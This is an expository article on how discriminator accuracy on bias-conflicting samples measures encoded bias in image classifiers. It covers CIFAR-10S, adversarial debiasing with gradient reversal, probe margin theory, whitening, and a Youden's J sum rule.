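# Discriminator accuracy on bias-conflicting samples as a measure of encoded bias, and its use in debiasing

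## Biased training data and the discriminator that looks for bias

In machine learning, a discriminator is a small neural network that predicts some property of an input, such as whether a photograph is in colour, from the features that another network has computed for that input. Researchers attach discriminators to image classifiers to test whether the classifier's features encode a property that should not affect its decisions, and also use them during training to remove that property from the features. Both uses rely on the discriminator's accuracy, which is hard to interpret when the unwanted property and the correct answer usually occur together in the training data. In *Gradient Based Activations for Accurate Bias-Free Learning*, Kurmi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) proposed judging the features by the discriminator's accuracy on images that break this pattern, and developed a debiasing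 method that uses the discriminator's right and wrong answers.

### Horses in colour, deer in greyscale

Kurmi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about horses and deer. Suppose most of the horse photographs in a training set are in colour and most of the deer photographs are in greyscale. A network can then separate the animals by their shape or by whether the image has any colour, and using colour works almost as well on the training images. A network that has learned to use colour may classify a greyscale horse as a deer.

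The class label, Y, is the answer the classifier should give, in this case horse or deer. The bias attribute, A, is a property that correlates with the class in the training data but that the classifier should not rely on, in this case whether the image is in colour or greyscale. The representation, Z, is the vector of learned features that the network computes from an image and passes to its final layers, which make the prediction. A discriminator predicts A from Z. Some authors call it a probe, an attacker or an adversary.

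Colour horses and greyscale deer are bias-aligned samples, because each has the bias attribute typical of its class in the training data. Greyscale horses and colour deer are bias-conflicting. The skew, κ, is the share of training samples that are bias-aligned. Alignment is defined by the training data, so a greyscale horse is still bias-conflicting even in a test set with equal numbers of greyscale and colour horses.

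Biased training data do not always harm a classifier. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning from Failure* using Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has a typical colour. They trained a network to name the digit on data that were 99% bias-aligned. On a test set where digit and colour were uncorrelated, it scored 50.34%, compared with 96.41% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. When they swapped the roles, so that the network had to name the colour and the digit was the bias attribute, the scores were 99.97% and 100%. They concluded that a bias attribute harms a classifier only when it is easier to learn than the class.

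### CIFAR-10S

Kurmi and colleagues developed their argument on CIFAR-10S, a dataset that reproduces the horse-and-deer situation under controlled conditions. It is derived from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided evenly among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) kept the classes and the number of training images and changed only the colour. In five classes, 95% of the training images are in colour and 5% are in greyscale; in the other five, the proportions are reversed.

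| | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Training, each of the five mostly-colour classes | 4,750 | 250 |
| Training, each of the five mostly-greyscale classes | 250 | 4,750 |
| Training, all ten classes | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Test, each class | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test, all ten classes | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The skew is therefore 0.95, with 47,500 bias-aligned training images and 2,500 bias-conflicting ones. Colour and greyscale are equally common overall, so a discriminator that always predicted "colour" would be right half the time.

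In CIFAR-10S, the class nearly determines the colour, but the colour still leaves five likely classes. In bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, knowing the class reduces the uncertainty about colour from 1 to 0.29, while knowing the colour reduces the uncertainty about the class only from 3.32 to 2.61. Nam and colleagues define a biased dataset more strictly, as one where the bias attribute leaves almost no uncertainty about the class. Colored MNIST fits their definition and CIFAR-10S does not, but both can be split into aligned and conflicting samples.

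Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on two copies of the CIFAR-10 test set, one in colour and one in greyscale, so every photograph appears once as a bias-aligned sample and once as a bias-conflicting sample. The two versions of each photograph show the same object in the same pose, so a difference in the classifier's accuracy between them comes from the colour and what the classifier has learned about it.

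A test set with the same skew as the training set would hide most of that difference. Kurmi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10S without any debiasing, and it scored 94.75% on bias-aligned test images and 82.30% on bias-conflicting ones. On the balanced test set this averages to about 88.5%. If 95% of the test images had been aligned, the same network would have scored 0.95 × 94.75 + 0.05 × 82.30, or 94.1%, and its errors on greyscale horses would barely have lowered the score. Wang and colleagues therefore treat mean accuracy on the balanced set as a sign of how far a model has avoided learning the correlation. Scoring the colour and greyscale copies separately does not replace the split by alignment, because each copy mixes aligned and conflicting images. Wang and colleagues' own undebiased network scored 89.0% on one copy and 88.0% on the other.

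The correlation between colour and class reduced accuracy on colour images. A network that Wang and colleagues trained only on greyscale images reached 93.0% on the colour test copy, four points above the network trained on CIFAR-10S. Lack of information cannot explain this gap, since a colour image contains everything in its greyscale version. The network trained on CIFAR-10S assigned colour images mostly to the five classes whose training images were mostly in colour. The effect is larger with less data. In *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021) kept 5% of the training images at the same skew. Accuracy on the colour copy fell to 41.04%, compared with 65.57% when they converted all of those training images to greyscale.

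Colour is a much simpler attribute than those that usually raise concern. Wang and colleagues point out that it has exactly two separate values, a network can detect it easily, and a linear formula converts one version into the other, none of which is true of gender. The skew in CIFAR-10S is also steep compared with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where they measured an average gender skew of 80% across facial attributes. Researchers still use CIFAR-10S because they can set the bias exactly. For instance, Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) used it in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* to study how compressing a training set into a few synthetic images affects bias, and they too tested on a balanced split.

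### Measuring with frozen features

To attach a discriminator, one treats the classifier as two parts. A feature extractor F turns an image x into the representation, and a classifier head C turns the representation into a class prediction. The discriminator D is a second branch that starts from the same point:

Z = F(x; θ_f), predicted class = C(Z; θ_c), predicted bias attribute = D(Z; θ_d)

The θs are the adjustable weights of each part. The discriminator receives only the features Z, not the image, so it can predict colour only from those features.

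To measure encoded bias, one trains F and C in the ordinary way, freezes F, and trains D to predict the bias attribute from the frozen features. The measure is D's accuracy on new images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out this procedure for any layer of a network and compared their probes to thermometers. They blocked the training signal from the probe to the model so that measuring the model could not change it. By their account, a probe tests whether a layer contains information about a given factor.

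"Present" has a restricted sense here because Alain and Bengio used linear probes, which succeed only if a flat boundary in feature space separates the values of the factor. To illustrate this, they compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person couldn't recognize the lion from it in time to escape. A weak probe can therefore miss information that a stronger one would recover.

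Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, applied the procedure to networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. They froze each feature extractor and trained a new final part to predict the patient's race, sex or age. The features carried a good deal of information about all three, although the networks had been trained to detect conditions such as an enlarged heart.

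### Adversarial training and gradient reversal

For debiasing, the feature extractor and the discriminator train together and against each other. Let L_c be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its class predictions get worse, and L_d the discriminator's loss on the bias attribute. The total is

L = L_c − λL_d

where λ is a positive constant chosen by the researcher. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the classifier head to make L small. It adjusts the discriminator to make L large, and since L_d enters with a minus sign, that amounts to making L_d small. The discriminator thus learns to predict the bias attribute as well as it can, while the feature extractor learns features that help the classifier and make the discriminator fail.

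A made-up example shows the effect of λ. If the bias attribute has two equally common values, a discriminator that gives each a probability of one half has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and one that is confident and correct has a loss near 0. Suppose one set of features gives L_c = 0.30 and L_d = 0.05, and another, with less colour information, gives L_c = 0.35 and L_d = 0.69. At λ = 1, the total losses L_c − λL_d are 0.25 and −0.34, so training favours the features with less colour information, although their classification loss is higher. At λ = 0.05, the totals are about 0.298 and 0.316, so training favours the features with more colour information. The extractor can push L_d above 0.69 for a while by making the discriminator confidently wrong, but a discriminator that keeps learning can always bring its loss back to 0.69 by giving each value a probability of one half.

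The usual way to train both sides at once is a device from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Neural networks learn by backpropagation: after each prediction, an algorithm works backwards through the layers and computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the direction of change that would reduce the loss. Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. On the way forward it passes the features on unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The resulting updates, with learning rate μ, are

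θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_c/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_c ← θ_c − μ ∂L_c/∂θ_c

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

A feature might be large for colour images and small for greyscale ones. The discriminator's weights lie beyond the reversal layer, so they receive the ordinary gradient and the discriminator learns to use the feature. The extractor receives the same gradient with its sign flipped, so its weights change to make the feature less predictive of colour. Ganin and Lempitsky note that without the flip, training would push the features of the two groups further apart, because that would make them easier for the discriminator to distinguish.

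Gradient reversal is still in use. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) describes a shared encoder with two outputs, one for a hiring score and one for the applicant's gender, with a reversal layer before the gender output. The design puts λ in the loss rather than in the reversal layer, so λ also scales the updates to the gender output.

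Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a classifier trained on labelled images from one source, such as computer-generated pictures, to work on unlabelled images from another, such as real photographs. Their discriminator predicted an image's source rather than a bias. A longer account, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), connects the method to a theorem that limits the error on the new source by the error on the old one, a distance between the two sets of features, and some further terms. One can estimate the distance as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the discriminator's error rate. The estimate is 2 when the discriminator makes no mistakes and 0 when it does no better than chance.

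Wang and colleagues applied adversarial training to CIFAR-10S and checked the result with new discriminators trained on the learned features. The discriminators predicted whether an image was in colour or greyscale with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% after it. By the formula above, the distance fell from 1.96 to 1.13. The classifier's own accuracy also fell, which Kurmi and colleagues attribute to the link between colour and class.

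### What an accurate discriminator has found

That link makes the discriminator's accuracy hard to interpret. On images with the skew of CIFAR-10S, a discriminator could predict "colour" whenever the features indicated a horse and be right 95% of the time, even if the features did not encode colour. Kurmi and colleagues therefore turned to bias-conflicting samples, where predicting colour from the class gives the wrong answer.

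Researchers who study language models face the same difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting neural networks, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that responds to how common a word is, because word frequency and part of speech are correlated. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) applies a requirement from the theory of psychological testing. A score for one property may correlate with another property, but it should not depend on the second once the first is held fixed. For the horses and deer, this means that among colour images alone, the discriminator's output should not change with the animal. High accuracy on skewed data does not establish this, because the discriminator may have found only the class in the representation, not the bias attribute.

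## How a discriminator picks up the class correlations of its data

A discriminator trained on skewed data can come to rely on the class for statistical or geometric reasons. Statistically, the class is useful evidence when the features carry only a weak trace of the bias attribute, so a discriminator that minimises its loss will use it. The geometric reason applies even when the bias features alone would give 100% accuracy. Many boundaries then fit the training data perfectly, and common training methods may produce one that also depends on the class.

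### The class as evidence

Suppose a discriminator has to tell colour from greyscale on CIFAR-10S, and the representation has two parts. The class features reveal the class exactly. The bias feature, b, tends to be high for colour images and low for greyscale ones, and once the colour is fixed it does not depend on the class. For an image from one of the five mostly-colour classes, Bayes' rule gives

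log [P(colour | Z) / P(greyscale | Z)] = log [κ / (1 − κ)] + log [p(b | colour) / p(b | greyscale)]

The left side is the log-odds of colour, which is positive when colour is more likely and negative when greyscale is. The class term, log [κ / (1 − κ)], depends only on the skew, and its sign is reversed for an image from a mostly-greyscale class. The other term is the evidence from the bias feature.

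The class term is 0 at κ = 0.5, 1.39 at κ = 0.8 and 2.94 at κ = 0.95, the skew of CIFAR-10S. At this skew, the discriminator classifies a horse as greyscale only if the value of b is more than 19 times as likely for a greyscale image as for a colour one. It therefore misclassifies a colour horse only if b exceeds that same threshold.

If b also varies with the class, the class term stays the same and the other term compares colour and greyscale images within the class. This second term is the within-class bias information, which is whatever in the representation still distinguishes the two values of the bias attribute among samples of one class.

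Training pushes the discriminator towards this formula because cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Using the class to predict colour reduces the loss even if the features contain no colour information. Giving each class's typical colour a probability of 0.95 lowers the average loss to 0.20, from 0.69 when each colour gets a probability of 0.5.

Let b be normally distributed around 1 for colour images and −1 for greyscale ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A discriminator that uses only b is right 84.1% of the time on both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples. If it adds the class term for κ = 0.95, its accuracy rises to 99.3% on aligned samples and falls to 31.8% on conflicting ones, which averages to 96.0% on data with the training skew. Adding the term lowers the loss because 95% of the samples are aligned.

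The discriminator gains less from using the class as the bias feature becomes more reliable. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the bias feature alone gives 97.7% accuracy, and adding the class raises overall accuracy only to 99.2%, with 89.7% on conflicting samples. If the bias feature is perfectly reliable, it outweighs any class term, and adding the class doesn't improve accuracy.

### A probe that uses the class without needing it

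A discriminator may use class information even when the bias features predict the bias perfectly. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this for linear probes, which decide by the sign of a weighted sum of the features.

The margin of a linear probe is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training sample, and the samples at that distance are its margin points. A maximum-margin probe has the largest possible margin. Logistic regression is a standard way to train a linear probe. If some linear boundary separates the training data, then under mild conditions the weights approach the maximum-margin direction as training continues indefinitely, which leads to the same boundary.

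Lemma 3.1 of the paper assumes the following:

- The representation is frozen and has separate coordinates for the two kinds of information, z = [z_m, z_p], where z_m holds the class features and z_p the bias features.
- A linear rule that uses only z_p predicts the bias attribute correctly for every training sample.
- The "clean" probe is the maximum-margin probe among those that use only z_p. On its margin points, some linear rule that uses only z_m also predicts the bias attribute correctly.
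- The features are centred on zero, so the boundary needs no constant term.

Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe has the form w_p·z_p + w_m·z_m with w_m ≠ 0, so it uses the class features even though it could reach 100% accuracy without them. The first two assumptions make a probe that ignores the class features as easy to find as possible. The correlation enters only through the third assumption, which concerns the few samples nearest the boundary.

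The proof starts from the clean probe, scaled so that its margin points have a score of 1 in the correct direction, and tilts it slightly towards the class features:

c_α(z) = α(w_p·z_p) + ‖w_p‖√(1 − α²)(ε·z_m)

Here ε is a unit vector in the class features that predicts the bias attribute on the margin points, and α is slightly below 1. The tilt leaves the length of the weight vector unchanged, so a higher score means a greater distance from the boundary. Each margin point's score loses 1 − α from the first term and gains a positive multiple of √(1 − α²) from the second. For a tilt by a small angle φ, the loss is about φ²/2 and the gain is proportional to φ, so a small enough tilt moves every margin point away from the boundary. The remaining samples already had scores above 1, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean probe,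 so the clean probe cannot be the maximum-margin probe.

### An example with two features

Four training samples are enough to show how a discriminator picks up class correlations. Each sample has a bias feature followed by a class feature. The bias attribute is the sign of the bias feature, and the class feature is positive for classes in which a positive bias attribute is typical.

| Training sample | Type | Score of the clean probe, weights (1, 0) | Score of the maximum-margin probe, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
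|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | aligned | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | conflicting | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | aligned | −1 | −1 |
| (−3, 1) | conflicting | −3 | −1 |

Both probes classify all four samples correctly. A sample's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of the weight vector. The clean probe's weight vector has length 1, so its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest sample, is 1. The vector (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71, which gives a margin of 1.41. No other weights give a larger margin, because (0.5, 0.5) is the shortest vector that gives the sample (1, 1) a score of at least 1, and it also gives (3, −1) a score of 1.

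The two probes disagree on a new conflicting sample with a weaker bias feature, (0.8, −1). The clean probe scores it 0.8 and classifies it correctly, while the maximum-margin probe scores it 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and gets it wrong. The maximum-margin probe predicts the positive value only if the bias feature exceeds a threshold, which is 1 for samples whose class feature is −1 and −1 for samples whose class feature is 1. The class shifts the threshold, as it does in the log-odds formula, but here the shift has no statistical basis in the training data.

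The shift also does not depend on how many samples are aligned. Half of the four samples are conflicting, so the skew is 0.5, and adding any number of copies of (1, 1) would leave the maximum-margin boundary where it is. The shift occurs because the aligned samples lie closer to the boundary. A skewed dataset makes this likely because it has more aligned samples. If the bias feature has the same distribution in both groups and κ = 0.95, the sample nearest to the clean boundary is aligned with probability 0.95. The lemma guarantees only that the class weight is not zero. If the conflicting samples were nearest, the weight would have the opposite sign and would shift the probe's predictions against the correlation.

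The maximum-margin probe is the clean one if the conflicting samples are equally close. If (1, −1) and (−1, 1) replace (3, −1) and (−3, 1), no rule based on the class feature classifies all the margin points correctly, and the maximum-margin weights are (1, 0). Kumar and colleagues proved that their condition on the margin points is necessary as well as sufficient when there is only one bias feature.

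Even in this favourable case, a probe reaches the clean boundary very slowly. Suppose 95% of the training samples are (1, 1) or its mirror image and 5% are (1, −1) or its mirror image, and logistic regression starts from zero weights with a learning rate of 0.01. The class weight is still 41% as large as the bias weight after 10,000 steps, and 18% as large after a million. The class weight settles near 1.47, which is half the class term for κ = 0.95, while the bias weight keeps growing. A discriminator trained for a realistic time therefore still relies partly on the class, and it will misclassify conflicting samples whose bias feature is weak enough.

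The lemma shows that a discriminator can use other features even when perfect bias features are available. It does not cover discriminators that have several layers or whose input features change during training.

### High-variance features and whitening

The scale of the features also affects how much a linear probe uses each one, even though rescaling leaves the information in them unchanged. In the four-sample example, halving the class feature gives training samples (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) with their mirror images, and the maximum-margin weights become (0.8, 0.4). The class feature then contributes 0.2 to the score of an aligned sample rather than 0.5. The probe gives the new conflicting sample, now (0.8, −0.5), a score of 0.44 and classifies it correctly.

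Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analysed this dependence on scale. They considered logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, which discourages large weights. When a linear boundary separates the data, the solution approaches the maximum-margin one as the penalty shrinks to zero. To compare directions in feature space fairly, they described each by its variance, λ_k, and by the weight v_k that the probe would give it if its variance were 1. In these terms the penalty is proportional to

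Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

A direction with a variance of 25 incurs one twenty-fifth of the penalty of a direction with a variance of 1 that has the same influence on the scores, because it needs a smaller weight. Among boundaries that fit the data equally well, the penalty therefore favours those that use high-variance directions, which Holstege and colleagues call "simple" features.

Whitening removes this preference. It centres the features, removes the correlations between them and rescales every direction to a variance of 1, so the penalty applies equally to all directions. It requires no labels and no knowledge of which correlation is unwanted. Standardisation is more common but not equivalent, because it rescales each feature separately and leaves the correlations between features in place.

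Holstege and colleagues trained their probes to predict the class, with the bias attribute as the unwanted cue. A discriminator instead predicts the bias attribute, with the class as the unwanted cue, but the mathematics is the same.

In their synthetic experiment, 1,000 training samples had one feature that followed the target and another that followed an attribute agreeing with the target 90% of the time. Both were equally reliable, but the unwanted feature was five times as large. Each sample also had many noise features. Logistic regression without whitening relied heavily on the large feature, and as the number of noise features grew, it could use them to memorise the 10% of samples on which the large feature was wrong. Its accuracy suffered on test data where the target and the attribute were uncorrelated. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise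 features than training samples, and was still much higher than without whitening when there were more.

They also derived the weights that a whitened maximum-margin probe approaches as the number of samples and the larger number of noise features both grow. With the reliability and skew used in the experiment, the wanted feature typically contributes 0.973 to the score and the unwanted one 0.021. Whitening removes the advantage of large features by giving them proportionally smaller weights, so the size of the unwanted feature doesn't affect its contribution. The unwanted feature still contributes because it is correlated with the class, and it contributes more when the features are less reliable. With group averages at 1 and −1, raising the standard deviation around each average from 0.1 to 1 would change the two contributions to 0.405 and 0.238.

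Whitening improved worst-group accuracy on two of three standard datasets. Holstege and colleagues fitted linear probes to the final features of trained networks and measured the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining class and attribute. On Waterbirds, where the probe has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the unwanted cue, whitening raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. Bird and background disagree in 240 of the 4,795 training images, so the skew is 0.95, as in CIFAR-10S. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, where the probe predicted hair colour and gender was the unwanted cue. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate and negation words are the unwanted cue. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation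 words may not be a high-variance feature and that the task may require them.

Whitening improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds even for probes trained on equal numbers of samples from every group. The tendency to rely on high-variance features can therefore affect a probe even after the correlation is removed from its training data.

Class features in a trained classifier are likely to be high-variance directions, because training moves the classes apart in feature space and differences between classes add to the variance. A discriminator could therefore use them easily. This is an inference, since Holstege and colleagues did not train probes to predict the bias attribute. Their closest supporting result is that class probes fitted without whitening lay mostly along the directions of largest variance, but this evidence is indirect because the penalty would favour those directions anyway.

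Whitening would not help in the original four-sample example. A maximum-margin probe on whitened features minimises the average squared score while keeping every sample's score at 1 or more in the correct direction. The weights (0.5, 0.5) already give every sample a score of exactly 1 or −1, so whitening leaves them unchanged. In the version with the smaller class feature, whitening would restore the larger reliance on the class. Holstege and colleagues also caution that whitening addresses only the preference for high-variance features, not the other reasons why probes use unwanted cues.

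### Probes for concepts that are absent

The most direct evidence that a probe can succeed by using correlated features comes from networks whose features do not encode the probed property. Kumar and colleagues trained text classifiers on data in which this property never varied, so it could not help with the task. For MultiNLI, the property was the presence of negation words, and they trained a network to recognise contradictions using only examples without them. In a synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the property was sentence length.

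They then trained probes to predict the property from the networks' features, using datasets with different degrees of skew. At κ = 0.5, where class and property were uncorrelated, the probes' accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy rose with κ, although the networks were the same. The chance result at κ = 0.5 indicates that the probes could use only the class to predict the property. A class-only discriminator, whose predictions depend on the class and on nothing else related to the bias attribute, would have an accuracy of κ if it identified the class perfectly.

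In another network, the features did encode sentence length, and a probe predicted it with about 94.5% accuracy at κ = 0.5. Accuracy again rose with the skew. The class can therefore inflate a probe's accuracy whether or not the features encode the property. Kumar and colleagues found related problems in adversarial training, and *Decodability Is Not Validity* also traces a probe's reliance on an unwanted property to the correlation in the probe's training data.

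Unwanted correlations can also involve concepts that are not class labels. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) studies concept activation vectors, directions in a network's feature space meant to represent concepts such as "horse" or "car". Researchers usually obtain them from the weights of a linear probe that separates images with the concept from images without it. Horses tend to appear in fields and cars on roads, so the probe may learn the surroundings.

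For each of 148 concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe on the features of ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected images without the concept that the probe had misclassified as containing it. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the concept, so the second "horse" probe was trained without any images of horses.

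The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images, half of which contained the concept, and the false-positive probes averaged 74%. The two kinds of probe also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

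The experiment shows that a probe can recognise a concept fairly well in new images without having learned from any examples of it. The figures do not mean that 74 of the 81 points come from the surroundings, because chance is 50% and a false positive may share real features with the concept, as a cow shares four legs and a coat with a horse. Part of the similarity between the two directions also comes from the procedure, because the first probe selected the second probe's training images.

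The standard probes could easily use such cues because the network's features had far more dimensions than there were training images. A linear boundary separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, so training accuracy could not distinguish a probe that used the concept from one that used its surroundings, as in the four-sample example. Which perfect boundary a probe learned depended on the training method. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that Adam, a widely used optimiser, finds noticeably different directions from ordinary gradient descent.

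More training images helped the standard probes but not those based on averages, which use the difference between the mean features of images with and without the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to rare counterexamples having little effect on an average. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show a field, the one without a field barely changes the mean, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to account for that photograph.

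In a further test, the researchers replaced the background of each test image with a random image that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of the standard probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, close to chance. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural and could confuse any probe, but the altered images still contained usable signs of the objects. Probes trained to match each object's outline were much less accurate on the original images, but their accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%.

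## What accuracy on bias-conflicting samples shows

Since the class alone can make a discriminator look accurate, Kurmi and colleagues examined its accuracy on images where the class points to the wrong answer. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10S without debiasing and trained a discriminator to predict colour or greyscale from its features. They then plotted the discriminator's accuracy on validation images, separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting ones. The discriminator was more accurate on the aligned images. Their argument runs as follows:

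1. On skewed data, a discriminator learns to use the class, because few training images separate the bias attribute from the class. Suppose that almost all images of digits are grey and the few coloured ones show a 4 or a 6. Recognising a 4 or a 6 then helps a discriminator to predict whether an image is coloured.
2. Using the class helps on aligned samples. A discriminator that answers "colour" for every horse is right about colour horses.
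3. It hurts on conflicting samples, because the same answer is wrong for greyscale horses.
4. A discriminator therefore performs well on conflicting samples "if and only if" the representation contains bias information.
5. Its accuracy on conflicting samples, rather than on the whole test set, therefore indicates bias.

The "if and only if" in step 4 combines two claims. The first is that bias information in the features leads to high conflicting accuracy. The earlier example of a noisy bias feature contradicts this, because adding the class term lowered the discriminator's conflicting accuracy from 84.1% to 31.8% although the features stayed the same. Features can therefore contain bias information even when the score is low. The second claim is that high conflicting accuracy requires bias information. This is nearly right, and a short calculation that also uses the aligned accuracy makes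 it exact.

### Overall accuracy depends on the test set

Let a be the discriminator's aligned accuracy, c its conflicting accuracy and s the share of test samples that are aligned. Then

overall accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·c

A class-only discriminator that identifies every class perfectly and always answers with that class's typical colour has a = 100% and c = 0%. Its accuracy is 95% on test data with the skew of CIFAR-10S, 50% on balanced data and 0% on conflicting samples alone. These scores differ only because the test data differ. The discriminator and the features stay the same, and the features need not contain any colour information beyond what the class implies.

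A single overall accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test set is aligned. Wang and colleagues reported that their discriminators' accuracy fell from 99.0% to 78.2% after adversarial training, but did not split either figure by alignment. If half of the images were aligned, 78.2% would mean that a and c add up to 156.4%, which would prove that colour information remained, as shown below. If 95% were aligned, a class-only discriminator could have scored up to 95%, so 78.2% would not show whether colour information remained. The 99.0% figure indicates colour information in both cases. When 95% of images are aligned, even a discriminator with perfect aligned accuracy needs a conflicting accuracy of 80% to reach 99.0% overall.

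The same problem arises whenever one group dominates a test set. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two automated judges that check a language model's answers for safety violations. Of 1,000 answers, 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other answers, while Judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. Judge B had the higher overall accuracy, 90% against 85%, mainly because over 90% of the answers were acceptable.

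Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, which does not depend on the groups' sizes. Judge A scores higher on it, with 0.81 against 0.75. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. Balanced accuracy is a rescaled version of J, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. J also solves the problem for discriminators, as long as it is applied within a class.

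### The sum rule for a class-only discriminator

A discriminator that responds only to the class makes the same prediction for the colour and greyscale copies of a CIFAR-10S test photograph, so it classifies exactly one of them correctly. If it predicts "colour" for a horse, for example, it is right on the aligned copy and wrong on the conflicting one. Its accuracies on aligned and conflicting samples therefore add up to 1.

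The rule does not require paired images or perfect recognition of the class. Suppose a class-only discriminator answers "colour" for a share q of all horses, perhaps because it mistakes some horses for deer or sometimes guesses. Nothing else related to colour affects its answers, so the share is q among colour horses and also q among greyscale horses. It is right about colour horses with probability q and about greyscale horses with probability 1 − q. Within the class,

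a + c = q + (1 − q) = 1

Now define

J = a + c − 1

Within one class, the aligned samples have one value of the bias attribute and the conflicting samples have the other, so this is Youden's J for predicting the attribute. A discriminator that uses only the class has J = 0. If J is above zero, the discriminator's outputs differ between colour and greyscale horses, which is possible only if their features differ too. A positive J therefore proves that the representation contains within-class bias information.

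With paired images, J is also the share of photographs for which the discriminator gets both copies right, minus the share for which it gets both wrong. To get both right, the discriminator must change its answer when the colour changes.

A discriminator can get information about colour from features that do not represent colour directly. For example, it could take the classifier's predicted class and output the typical colour of that class. This discriminator is not class-only in the sense used here, because the predicted class may depend on the image's colour. The undebiased classifier of Kurmi and colleagues misclassified 17.70% of conflicting test images but only 5.25% of aligned ones. Suppose that it placed 12% of the conflicting images in classes whose typical colour matched the image, for example by classifying a greyscale horse as a deer, and 3% of the aligned images in classes whose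 typical colour did not match. The discriminator would then have an aligned accuracy of 97% and a conflicting accuracy of 12%, so J would be 0.09. The positive value is correct, since the features do differ between colour and greyscale images of the same class.

### J and the distance between feature distributions

J also sets a lower limit on how much the features differ. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

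TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Let P be the distribution of the representation Z for colour horses and Q the distribution for greyscale horses. Let S be the set of feature vectors for which the discriminator answers "colour". Its aligned accuracy is P(S) and its conflicting accuracy is 1 − Q(S), so

J = P(S) + 1 − Q(S) − 1 = P(S) − Q(S) ≤ TV(P, Q)

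A J of 0.31 therefore shows that the total variation distance is at least 0.31.

The best possible discriminator reaches this bound. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues proved that the smallest possible balanced error rate for predicting a two-valued attribute is ½(1 − TV). The balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two values, equals ½(1 − J), so the largest possible J is TV. A discriminator reaches this maximum by answering "colour" wherever the features are more likely for a colour horse than for a greyscale one.

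Their theorem compares the two groups across the whole population, but here it is important to apply it within a single class. On data with the skew of CIFAR-10S, a perfect class-only discriminator correctly identifies 95% of colour images and 95% of greyscale images. J would be 0.90 across the whole population but 0 within each class. The population value correctly shows that the features of colour and greyscale images differ, but they differ because the two groups contain different animals and vehicles.

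Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, used the same quantity to limit unfair decisions. Their discriminator maximises the sum of its accuracies on two groups minus 1, which is J for the whole population. They proved that the rate of positive decisions by any yes-or-no classifier using the same features can differ between the groups by at most the largest achievable J. A second version compares only group members with the same true label. For horses, this means that if the total variation distance is 0.10, no yes-or-no decision based on the features can be more than ten percentage points more common for colour horses than for greyscale ones.

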